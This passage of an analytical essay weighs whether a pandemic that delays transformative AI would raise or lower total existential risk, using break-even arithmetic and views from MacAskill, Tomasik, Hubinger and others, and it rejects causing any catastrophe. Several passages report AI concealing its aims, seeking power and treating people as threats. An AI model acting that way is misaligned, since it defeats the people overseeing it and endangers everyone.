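Suppose b is 2 per cent. If AI is equally dangerous in both transitions, at 10 per cent, the total risk after the pandemic is 11.8 per cent. For the pandemic to reduce the total risk, p₂ would have to fall below about 8.2 per cent. If p₁ is 50 per cent, p₂ need only fall below about 49 per cent.

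| Risk from AI without the pandemic (p₁) | Break-even p₂ if b is 2% | Break-even p₂ if b is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.1% | Impossible |
| 10% | 8.2% | 0% |
| 25% | 23.5% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 49.0% | 44.4% |
| 90% | 89.8% | 88.9% |

People who are pessimistic about AI therefore need to expect very little improvement. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 5 per cent has to believe that survivors would cut it by almost two-fifths, while someone who puts it at 50 per cent needs a cut of only a fiftieth. This is because a background catastrophe during the wait adds to the total risk only if AI would otherwise have gone well.

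The same arithmetic can make the pandemic look very bad. In MacAskill's illustration, AI carries a 5 per cent risk the first time and 20 per cent the second. With b at 2 per cent, the total risk after the pandemic would be 21.6 per cent, more than four times the risk on the present course.

People disagree widely about p₁. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers who work on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Their median estimate was 25 per cent and the middle half ran from 14 to 50 per cent, though people who choose this work probably worry more than most experts. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together sceptics and people who were worried about AI. The two groups' forecasts of existential catastrophe from AI began about 20 percentage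 points apart, and neither group moved much towards the other. The researchers expected the best short-term test they found to close only about one point of that gap. If a sceptic puts the risk below b, the pandemic cannot lower their estimate of the total, however well the survivors do.

These totals include every kind of existential catastrophe. If we counted only catastrophes caused by AI, the pandemic would seem to help even when p₂ equalled p₁, because a different existential catastrophe would already have happened in some of the futures where AI might have caused one. If p₁ and p₂ are both 10 per cent and b is 2 per cent, the chance of an AI catastrophe falls to 9.8 per cent, but the chance of any existential catastrophe rises.

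The totals also leave out differences between good futures and mediocre ones. Suppose the pandemic lowers the risk from AI from 50 to 40 per cent. With b at 2 per cent, humanity's chance of avoiding existential catastrophe rises from 50 to 58.8 per cent. But the gain would disappear if survivors who avoided catastrophe built a world 15 per cent less valuable than we would have. MacAskill suspects that such effects matter at least as much as the change in existential risk, but he is not sure whether they would be good or bad.

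### How large is the background risk?

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* divides existential risks into state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike or nuclear war, builds up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable to it. AI is a step risk, which comes with a particular event, such as the invention of a dangerous technology, and does not grow merely because time passes.

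Using Ord's figures, the essay puts total state risk at about 0.003 per cent a year. Its guess is that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. A year's delay would then remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. Even if a pandemic slowed research to a tenth of its normal speed, the ratio would still be about 30 to 1.

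The one-point figure is a guess, and the 0.003 per cent applies to a world with functioning governments. A hungry world with several collapsing nuclear states would face a higher annual risk. Still, state risks would have to be far higher than Ord thinks to become the main objection to a delay of ten or twenty years.

Step risks from technologies other than AI are much larger. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made risks and 1 in 50 from other human-made risks. Together these come to about 8 per cent, close to his 10 per cent for AI. According to the essay, it would therefore be unwise to delay superintelligence for hundreds of years, although state risks alone would allow it. An aligned superintelligence might protect people from the other technologies, so building it before they arrive has some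 advantage.

A pandemic would affect these technologies as well as AI. If it stopped most advanced research, humanity would come no closer to the dangerous inventions until that research resumed, and b would grow slowly. The trouble would come during recovery, because biology needs less industry than advanced chip-making does. Survivors might be able to engineer diseases again decades before they could build an AI that helped to stop them. On the present course, AI is likely to come first or at about the same time.

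If we spread the 8 per cent evenly over a century, a 25-year delay carries a background risk of about 2 per cent, the figure used above. That is a fair guess for a pandemic that killed a third of every region without causing a collapse. After a collapse, the delay could last a century or more, and even the most optimistic estimates of recovery include a chance of up to a few per cent that industry never returns, so a value of 10 per cent or more for b seems reasonable. Strictly, b should include only the risk beyond what humanity would face before transformative AI without the pandemic, but this correction is small if transformative AI is only a few years away.

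The allowance for unforeseen dangers is the least reliable part of this sum. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) discusses a model in which four safeguards against AI each have an even chance of failing, so that all four fail 6.25 per cent of the time. If we add one unknown safeguard with the same odds, the figure halves. If we then learn that the unknown safeguard was four separate ones, it drops to 0.39 per cent, although only our way of counting what we don't know has changed. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving unknown possibilities a number or even a range. The same objection applies to unknown dangers after a pandemic, so the break-even figures depend on a value of b that nobody can check.

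Arturo Macías thinks most people badly underrate the danger of waiting for advanced AI. In an essay written after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, he argues that a financial crash or a drought cannot end civilisation by itself, but it makes war more likely, and any war between nuclear powers may escalate. He once hoped that trade and more open government would slowly remove this danger, but Russia and China then became more autocratic within a decade. If the risk of nuclear war does not fall, he argues, an accident will happen sooner or later. He therefore wants people to build advanced AI as fast as possible, because it could govern without belonging to any nation or faction.

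His funnel fits a pandemic well, since a state that had lost a third of its people might blame a rival or fear an attack. But his conclusion also depends on how likely a nuclear war is to be existential. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, or about 63 per cent over a century. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1 per cent a century, which would mean that about one such war in 630 is existential. If the true proportion were one in twenty, twenty years of waiting would add about one percentage point of existential risk. For someone who puts the risk from AI at 50 per cent, a small improvement in safety would outweigh that increase. One reader told Macías that AI seemed more dangerous than nuclear war, and that they would gladly accept another decade of nuclear risk for another decade of alignment research.

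Macías also argues that our seeing no alien civilisations in the galaxy is evidence against AI often destroying the species that builds it. If it often did, he says, those AIs would still be there and we might see them spreading, whereas a nuclear war leaves nothing to spread. But civilisations that succeeded in building friendly AI ought to be visible too, so seeing none may mean only that few civilisations get as far as building such AI.

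The stronger form of his worry is about repeated setbacks. A nuclear war during the recovery might not be existential, but it would start another delay with its own background risk. If there were three setbacks, each with a background risk of 2 per cent, and the eventual risk from AI were 10 per cent, the total risk would be 15.3 per cent (1 − 0.98³ × 0.9), compared with 11.8 per cent after one setback.

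### Is the present attempt better than a typical one?

Someone who knows nothing about the survivors might expect them to handle AI about as well as a typical civilisation. That would be an improvement only if the present world is doing worse than typical. MacAskill thinks society is on track to handle AI unusually well, though he calls this a low bar, so he expects a second attempt to be more dangerous than the first.

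He appeals to regression to the mean. Very tall parents tend to have children who are tall but closer to average height, because the parents' height was partly due to luck that the children do not inherit. If the present world's good institutions are partly due to luck, new ones would probably be worse. Someone who thinks the present world is unusually reckless can use the same argument to expect improvement.

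We can write this as

p₂ = (1 − s)p₁ + sm

Here m is the risk in a typical civilisation and s is the share of our difference from it that the pandemic would erase. Suppose m is 20 per cent and s is one-half. The survivors' risk is then 12.5 per cent if the present risk is 5 per cent, and 35 per cent if the present risk is 50 per cent. A pandemic that left most governments and companies in place would put s near zero, and regression to the mean would hardly matter. A collapse lasting centuries might bring s close to 1.

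Nobody has seen another civilisation build advanced AI, so m is unknown. MacAskill's main evidence that the present is unusual is that it is liberal and democratic. He has acknowledged that others have challenged him on this, that the case does not feel very strong to him, and that someone living now might be biased towards it for obvious reasons.

Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) is less flattering, saying that our civilisation doesn't conspicuously "have its act together" and that we can easily imagine a more reflective, cautious and cooperative one. But we can also imagine a world whose people had lost all goodwill towards each other, or one under a narrow-minded global government. By that description, the present is somewhere in the middle, so regression to the mean gives little reason to expect the survivors to do better or worse. The reader who answered Macías was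 harsher, calling civilisation today "woefully inadequate" to handle nuclear weapons or advanced AI for long. A colleague of MacAskill's thought that rebuilding might even help, because people could see how earlier institutions had failed and would be free of the interests that keep those institutions in place.

If the survivors were less competent, several safeguards would weaken together, so the effect could be larger than it sounds. Grossi discusses a model by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne in which humanity survives if any one of four safeguards holds: AI never becomes extremely powerful, people ban the research, AI systems have harmless goals, or people can detect and disable the harmful ones. Raising each safeguard's chance of failure from 50 to 60 per cent more than doubles the chance that all four fail, from 6.25 to 13 per cent. Grossi adds that the safeguards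 depend on one another. For instance, if the best tool for watching AI is other AI, a failure of alignment makes a failure of oversight more likely.

Grossi also describes how a halt could raise the later risk. After a frightening accident, people cut off funding for AI research, but powerful AI arrives anyway, mostly by improving itself, and the methods for controlling it are out of date. Grossi compares this to nuclear power, where accidents discouraged research that might have produced safer reactors. A pandemic could have the same effect without anyone intending it. In Grossi's scenario, the new AI also reads that humanity tried to prevent its existence and treats people as a threat. A pandemic would avoid that problem because nobody would have tried to prevent AI.

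### Chance and ignorance

All these calculations treat our uncertainty about AI risk as chance, but much of it may be ignorance. If a coin has either two heads or two tails and you don't know which, you should give heads a 50 per cent chance on the first toss, as you would with a fair coin. But if the trick coin lands heads on the first toss, it will land heads on every later one.

Readers of MacAskill's model pointed out that if alignment is either easy or impossible, a civilisation that has solved it once can probably solve it again, so repeating the transition adds less risk than his formula implies. He agreed that this was important. A pandemic before transformative AI is different, because nobody has yet attempted the transition. The survivors would know no more than we do about how hard alignment is, and if the outcome depended only on that difficulty, p₂ would equal p₁. The delay would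 then add the background risk without reducing the risk from AI.

The truth is probably a mixture. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that alignment is so easy that people are sure to succeed, a 30 per cent chance that it is so hard that they are sure to fail, and a 40 per cent chance that the outcome depends on how careful they are. If people on the present course would fail in half of the cases that depend on care, the total risk of failure is 30 + 20 = 50 per cent. A delay can change only the 20 percentage points that come from those cases.

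| Failures in the cases that depend on care | Risk from AI | Total if b is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 31.4% |
| A quarter | 40% | 41.2% |
| Half, as on the present course | 50% | 51.0% |
| Three-quarters | 60% | 60.8% |
| All | 70% | 70.6% |

To break even, survivors would have to bring failures in the middle group down from 50 to about 47 per cent. That is still easy, but it gets harder as the middle group shrinks. If only 10 per cent of the probability depended on care, with 45 per cent on either side, they would have to bring failures in that group down to about 40 per cent. With that split and a background risk of 10 per cent, they could not break even at all. So a small improvement is enough for pessimists only if they think the danger comes from something that extra time or different people could change.

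Forethought has a general formula for this effect. Let p be the true chance of success, and assume that a given effort always shifts the odds by the same proportion. The effort then raises the chance of success by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is one-half and almost nothing when success is nearly certain or nearly impossible. If we don't know p, the expected effect is proportional to

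p̄(1 − p̄) − variance

where p̄ is our average estimate and the variance measures how widely our guesses are spread. In the 30/40/30 example the average is one-half, so a world in which everything depended on care would score 0.25. The variance is 0.15, which leaves 0.10, and the same effort achieves 60 per cent less. The discount applies equally to harm, since worse governments cannot ruin an attempt that was sure to fail. But the background risk stays the same, so ignorance about difficulty weakens the case for a delay more than the case against one.

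Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that the difficulty of alignment could still be anywhere from trivial to that of the Apollo programme, or perhaps harder. He thinks current models are fairly well aligned, but that researchers have not yet met the problems most likely to be hard. People can still read and understand what today's models do, and the models are bad at hiding their faults. Hubinger worries most about training AI to pursue goals in the world over long periods, which might reward it for gathering power and concealing its aims. At the start of 2024 he put the chance of this being catastrophic at 20 to 25 per cent, and in late 2025 he still thought researchers had barely encountered it. Further work could settle such questions, so a good part of his uncertainty reflects ignorance rather than chance.

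*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) describes a scale with roughly the same three groups as the example. On the easy levels, the main dangers are reckless developers, deliberate misuse and institutions that fail at technically simple tasks. On the middle levels, researchers must solve increasingly hard technical problems. At the far end, alignment is probably impossible in practice.

The boundaries between these groups aren't fixed, though. Even the easy cases require basic competence, and a desperate, badly governed world might fail at something today's companies would get right. Some problems that are hopeless within five years may be solvable within sixty. A delay could also help survivors discover that they couldn't solve alignment, and they would escape the danger if they then managed to ban advanced AI permanently. Each of these possibilities enlarges the part of the risk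 that a pandemic could change, for better or worse.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has studied how to prioritise problems when we have very little idea of our chances of success, starts from simple models of ignorance. One way to apply this approach is to suppose that alignment needs between 1,000 and 10 million more person-years of research, with each tenfold range equally likely. The roughly 1,100 people now in AI safety would complete 2,200 person-years in two years, giving them about a 9 per cent chance of finishing in time. If a pandemic left half of them at work but gave them eight years, they would complete 4,400 person-years and have a 16 per cent chance. That gain of seven or eight percentage points is well above a 2 per cent background risk.

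The calculation counts only human labour. On the present course, AI systems might do more alignment research in those two years than all the human researchers combined. If they did three times as much, the total would be 8,800 person-years and the chance of finishing would be about 24 per cent. A pandemic that shut the systems down would then lower that chance, even though it quadrupled the time.

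## What the answer would change in practice

Some of these calculations may favour a delay, but none of the writers who think a setback might reduce AI risk recommends causing a pandemic. Most of the reasons against causing one would hold even if those writers were sure it would help. Whether people who fear AI should do less to prevent a pandemic is harder to answer.

### Reasons not to welcome a catastrophe

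Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk rules out supporting a catastrophe even if it would improve cooperation, and says people should probably still oppose catastrophes wherever doing so takes very few resources. He gives his general argument for respecting other people's aims in the center's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014). Suppose two clubs with opposing views share a fair, and each can either help organise the whole event or work only on its own stall. By its own reckoning, each club scores 10 if both help and 7.5 if neither does. If only one helps, the selfish club scores 20 and the helpful one loses 2.5. At a single fair, each club does better by being selfish, whatever the other does. But there may be another fair next year, and people remember who let them down, which gives each club a reason to help.

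People who work on AI safety need governments, voters and health officials to take their warnings seriously and accept limits on AI. If those groups learned that safety researchers regarded mass death as useful, they would stop listening, even if the researchers' calculations were correct.

Most of these reasons apply only if other people find out, so Tomasik asks whether it would be all right to work against their aims in secret. He thinks not, because one slip could ruin a reputation and deception may show in ways the deceiver doesn't notice, though he admits that this view may rest a little on faith. He also argues that anyone's moral views could be mistaken and that other people's disagreement is some evidence that they are, which is a reason not to work against others even if they never find out.

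A simpler reason, from ordinary morality, is that killing people is wrong. Even philosophers who give enormous weight to the far future leave room for this reason. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, argues that when the stakes are very high, people ought to choose an option close to the best one available, but only where there are "no serious side-constraints". Side-constraints are moral limits on what anyone may do to bring about a good result. The paper allows that some acts, such as torture, may be wrong however much is at stake. Causing a pandemic would plainly break such a limit. Failing to prevent one is a less clear case, so the limit doesn't settle how much anyone should spend on prevention.

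There are also better ways to gain time. MIRI has drafted a treaty that would gather the expensive chips used for AI into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. One of its researchers discusses a similar treaty in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky points out that people who feared nuclear war after 1945 built an international system to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines. The United States and the Soviet Union both cooperated with much of that system. A treaty would leave safety researchers alive and at work, and governments could extend it if they needed longer. This reason wouldn't apply for someone who thought governments would never sign a treaty, but the others would.

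Uncertainty about whether a pandemic would help is the only one of these reasons that would disappear if we knew the answer. For now it is a strong reason, because nobody can measure the background risk or predict how well survivors would handle AI. Even Yudkowsky added a note to *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* saying that trying to slow the economy would probably achieve very little, and that many ways of doing it were risky. He was asking only whether a good person should avoid chances to help the economy grow. He was reluctant to promote his own ideas for faster growth, such as a road network for robotic electric cars, but that is far less drastic than letting a third of humanity die.

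### Pandemics and AI as priorities

For someone who cares mainly about AI risk, the answer affects how much preventing a pandemic is worth. Making a pandemic one percentage point less likely changes total existential risk by one-hundredth of the difference between the total risk with a pandemic and the total risk without one. The table shows three examples, each with a background risk of 2 per cent.

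| AI risk on the present course | AI risk after a pandemic | Total risk after a pandemic | Effect of making the pandemic one point less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11.8% | Total risk falls by 0.018 points |
| 5% | 20% | 21.6% | Total risk falls by 0.166 points |
| 50% | 40% | 41.2% | Total risk rises by 0.088 points |

These effects are small. If the chance of a pandemic is 10 per cent, cutting AI risk on the present course by one percentage point lowers total risk by 0.9 points, because there is a 90 per cent chance that the present course continues. If AI risk is 10 per cent with or without a pandemic, prevention would have to cut the chance of a pandemic by 50 points to match that, which is impossible when the chance is only 10 per cent. If AI risk is 5 per cent on the present course but 20 per cent for survivors of a pandemic, a cut of about five and a half points would be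 enough.

The example with a 50 per cent risk counts only pandemics that leave survivors, so it doesn't show that pandemics should be neglected. Work that prevents those pandemics would also prevent some that would kill everyone. In the 2008 survey, the median estimates for an engineered pandemic were a 10 per cent chance of more than a billion deaths and a 2 per cent chance of extinction, so about one in five of the pandemics that killed more than a billion people would kill everyone.

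Suppose a measure makes all of these pandemics less likely in the same proportion, cutting their combined chance from 10 per cent to 9. The chance of extinction from a pandemic then falls by 0.2 points. Humanity would have survived AI in half of those cases, so this lowers total risk by 0.1 points. The other 0.8 points come from pandemics that would have reduced AI risk, so preventing them adds about 0.07 points. On balance, the measure lowers total risk by about 0.03 points, before counting the lives it saves.

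That margin is small, and the result reverses for natural pandemics, which respondents thought much less likely to kill everyone. But people who expect a delay to help would still have a reason, consistent with that view, to support work against engineered diseases.

The same figures are relevant to an older dispute about whether to focus almost entirely on preventing extinction. Luke Muehlhauser, then at MIRI, argued that AI might be the most urgent danger because enough people would survive most other disasters, in bunkers if need be, while a superintelligence could seek out the survivors. In his essay for Open Philanthropy, Beckstead recommended a "dual focus" on extinction and on disasters that kill hundreds of millions. He thought the two threatened humanity's long-run future about equally, because the smaller disasters are much more likely and civilisation might not fully recover from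 them. He made a possible exception for AI, where extinction might be about as likely as a lesser catastrophe. He also thought broad support might be much easier to win for preventing the smaller disasters.

Given the survey's figures for engineered pandemics, Beckstead's position depends on how badly survivors would handle AI. If AI risk is 10 per cent with or without a pandemic, more than 90 per cent of the benefit of prevention comes from avoiding extinction. If the risk is 5 per cent without a pandemic but 20 per cent for survivors of one, about 40 per cent of the benefit comes from avoiding pandemics that leave survivors. The case for a dual focus is therefore much stronger for people who expect survivors to handle AI much worse than we would.

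MacAskill made a similar comparison for setbacks that follow a successful transition. If AI risk in each transition and the chance of a setback after each success are both 10 per cent, cutting AI risk by one percentage point does about as much good as cutting the chance of a setback by ten points, which would eliminate setbacks altogether. If AI risk is instead 50 per cent, cutting it by one point does as much good as cutting the chance of a setback by 3.6 points.

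Counting setbacks makes more difference to how other dangers rank. If there were a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear war that forced a second transition to transformative AI, and that transition carried a 10 per cent existential risk, this would add 0.5 percentage points to Ord's 0.1 per cent estimate for nuclear war, making it six times as high.

None of these ratios includes cost, and reducing one risk by a percentage point may cost far less than reducing another by the same amount. Tomasik guessed that altruists would do more good by working directly on cooperation over AI than by preventing catastrophes, because such work had less funding and led more directly to the result he wanted.

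### When prevention is worth most

One of MacAskill's readers argued that preventing a setback becomes more valuable as the world gets further through the dangerous period. If AI carries a 10 per cent risk and the future is worth V if we survive it, the world is worth 0.9V before the transition and V afterwards, so a later catastrophe destroys more value. The next table extends this argument to a pandemic that erases all progress through that period, again assuming a 2 per cent background risk.

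| How much of the AI risk humanity has already survived | Change in total risk if AI risk is 10% now and 10% for survivors | Change in total risk if AI risk is 50% now and 40% for survivors |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.8 points | −8.8 points |
| Half | +6.8 points | +16.2 points |
| All | +11.8 points | +41.2 points |

In the more pessimistic case, a pandemic would go from helping AI safety to harming it once the remaining risk fell below about 41 per cent. People who think a delay would help today should therefore expect to change their minds if AI development goes well. Safety research also makes pandemic prevention more valuable, because the safer the present attempt at developing AI becomes, the more the world would lose by starting again.

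The setback could be shorter than the century in MacAskill's model. Another reader suggested that losing ten years could make people repeat much of the dangerous period, and that such smaller catastrophes are more likely. MacAskill thinks a catastrophe would be a very serious loss even if people had solved only half of the alignment problem when it struck.

Late setbacks may be less likely, though. Once AI systems and robots can do most human work, a disease can't stop them, and a few surviving systems could preserve the practical expertise of nearly every field. If that is right, the most important time to prevent a pandemic is shortly before machines can keep industry going without people.

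Engineered pandemics may also be most likely at about that time. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that AI speeds up biological research in general, so dangerous knowledge will arrive sooner even if every AI system refuses to help with weapons. If AI produces a century of progress in ten years, governments will have ten years to respond instead of a hundred. The essay therefore argues against rushing to build superintelligence to protect against disease.

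One commenter objected that the argument assumes AI will speed up dangerous research but not defences. In software, for example, defenders with early access to a powerful model can fix flaws before attackers find them. Another commenter thought that biological threats were harder to defend against than software attacks, and that the United States was less prepared for a pandemic than it had been before COVID-19. A third suggested directing AI towards monitoring and other defensive work, which might not protect people for ever but could gain a lot of time. This suggestion looks sensible whichever of the first two commenters is right.

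MacAskill also thinks the possibility of late setbacks is a reason for donors to save some money until after superintelligence arrives. A reader replied that aligned AI would probably create so much wealth that today's savings would hardly matter, and that a collapse might wipe them out anyway.

### Measures that are good on either answer

Pandemic prevention comes first because it saves lives, whatever its effect on AI risk. Filtering indoor air and testing sewage for new diseases would help against both natural and engineered pandemics, and neither speeds up AI.

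Governments could also stockpile good masks for the people who run power grids, water systems and food supplies, and plan to house some of them at work. If these workers can stay on the job, a pandemic that kills a third of the population is less likely to make society collapse. Both sides should want this, because those who fear a damaged world want to keep order and working institutions, and those who hope for more research time need researchers to have food and electricity. Protecting the engineers who keep chip factories running is more contentious, because it would shorten the delay to transformative AI.

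Printed archives of safety research are cheap. MacAskill suggests keeping copies on paper, microfilm or etched metal in several places, and thinks that printing the main papers could do a great deal of good for its cost. One of his readers had already made a downloadable collection but hadn't updated it for a couple of years, and another proposed adding the most important papers each year. Survivors may well remember how to build AI, so the archive should prioritize safety methods, including failed ones, and the reasons people were worried. It would be of little use in a mild pandemic but would do no harm.

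AI companies and regulators need a plan for overseeing AI with few staff. A company could decide in advance how many people it needs to monitor its systems and test new ones, train deputies for each role, and stop training stronger models if its staff falls below that number. Regulators could do the same for inspections. Without such a rule, a company that had lost half its safety team might carry on as usual, because its computers would still be running. A company that followed the rule alone would risk falling behind its rivals, so governments would need to apply it to every company, and agreeing on it would be much easier before an emergency.

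Tomasik disagrees with others about measures meant to help humanity recover, such as disaster shelters and space colonies. Most other people value these measures in large part because they help humanity survive. Tomasik wanted to prevent catastrophes because of the disorder they cause, which a shelter doesn't prevent. A shelter does make humans more likely to survive and later spread through space, which negative utilitarians fear because of the suffering it might bring.

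His other objection, which doesn't depend on this ethical view, is that leaders who expect to be safe in a shelter may take more risks with everyone else's lives. That applies much more to private bunkers than to an archive of printed papers. He also makes an exception for measures that help keep society stable in disasters short of extinction, which would cover protecting essential workers and probably AI oversight. An archive meant for use after a collapse is harder to fit into that exception. But in *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems*, he says that people who care mainly about suffering should accept other people's hopes of settling space, as long as those people work harder to reduce the suffering it might cause. By that principle, he could accept the archive too, especially if it included research on preventing suffering.
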